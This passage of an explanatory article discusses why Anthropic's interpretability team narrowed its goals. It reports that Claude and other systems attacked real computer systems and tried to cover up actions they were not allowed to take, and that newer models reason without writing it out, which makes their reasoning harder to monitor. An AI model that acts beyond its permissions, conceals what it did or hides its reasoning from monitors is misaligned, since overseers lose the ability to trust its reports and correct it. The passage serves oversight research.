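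Models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who want to catch misbehaviour will have to inspect activations.

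The team also has incidents to investigate in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what led to its decision. Answering this for one incident requires evidence about a particular set of activations, which is a much smaller job than listing everything the model contains. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, and a list of one finished model's contents would not be enough for that.

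In giving these reasons, Anthropic concedes only that its safety work cannot wait for a full account of the models it is already releasing. The reasons would apply even if a complete decomposition were possible but took ten years, so they do not imply that it is impossible. They are also not a verdict on Cammarata's essay, since the team's priorities had been shifting for most of a year before many people read it.
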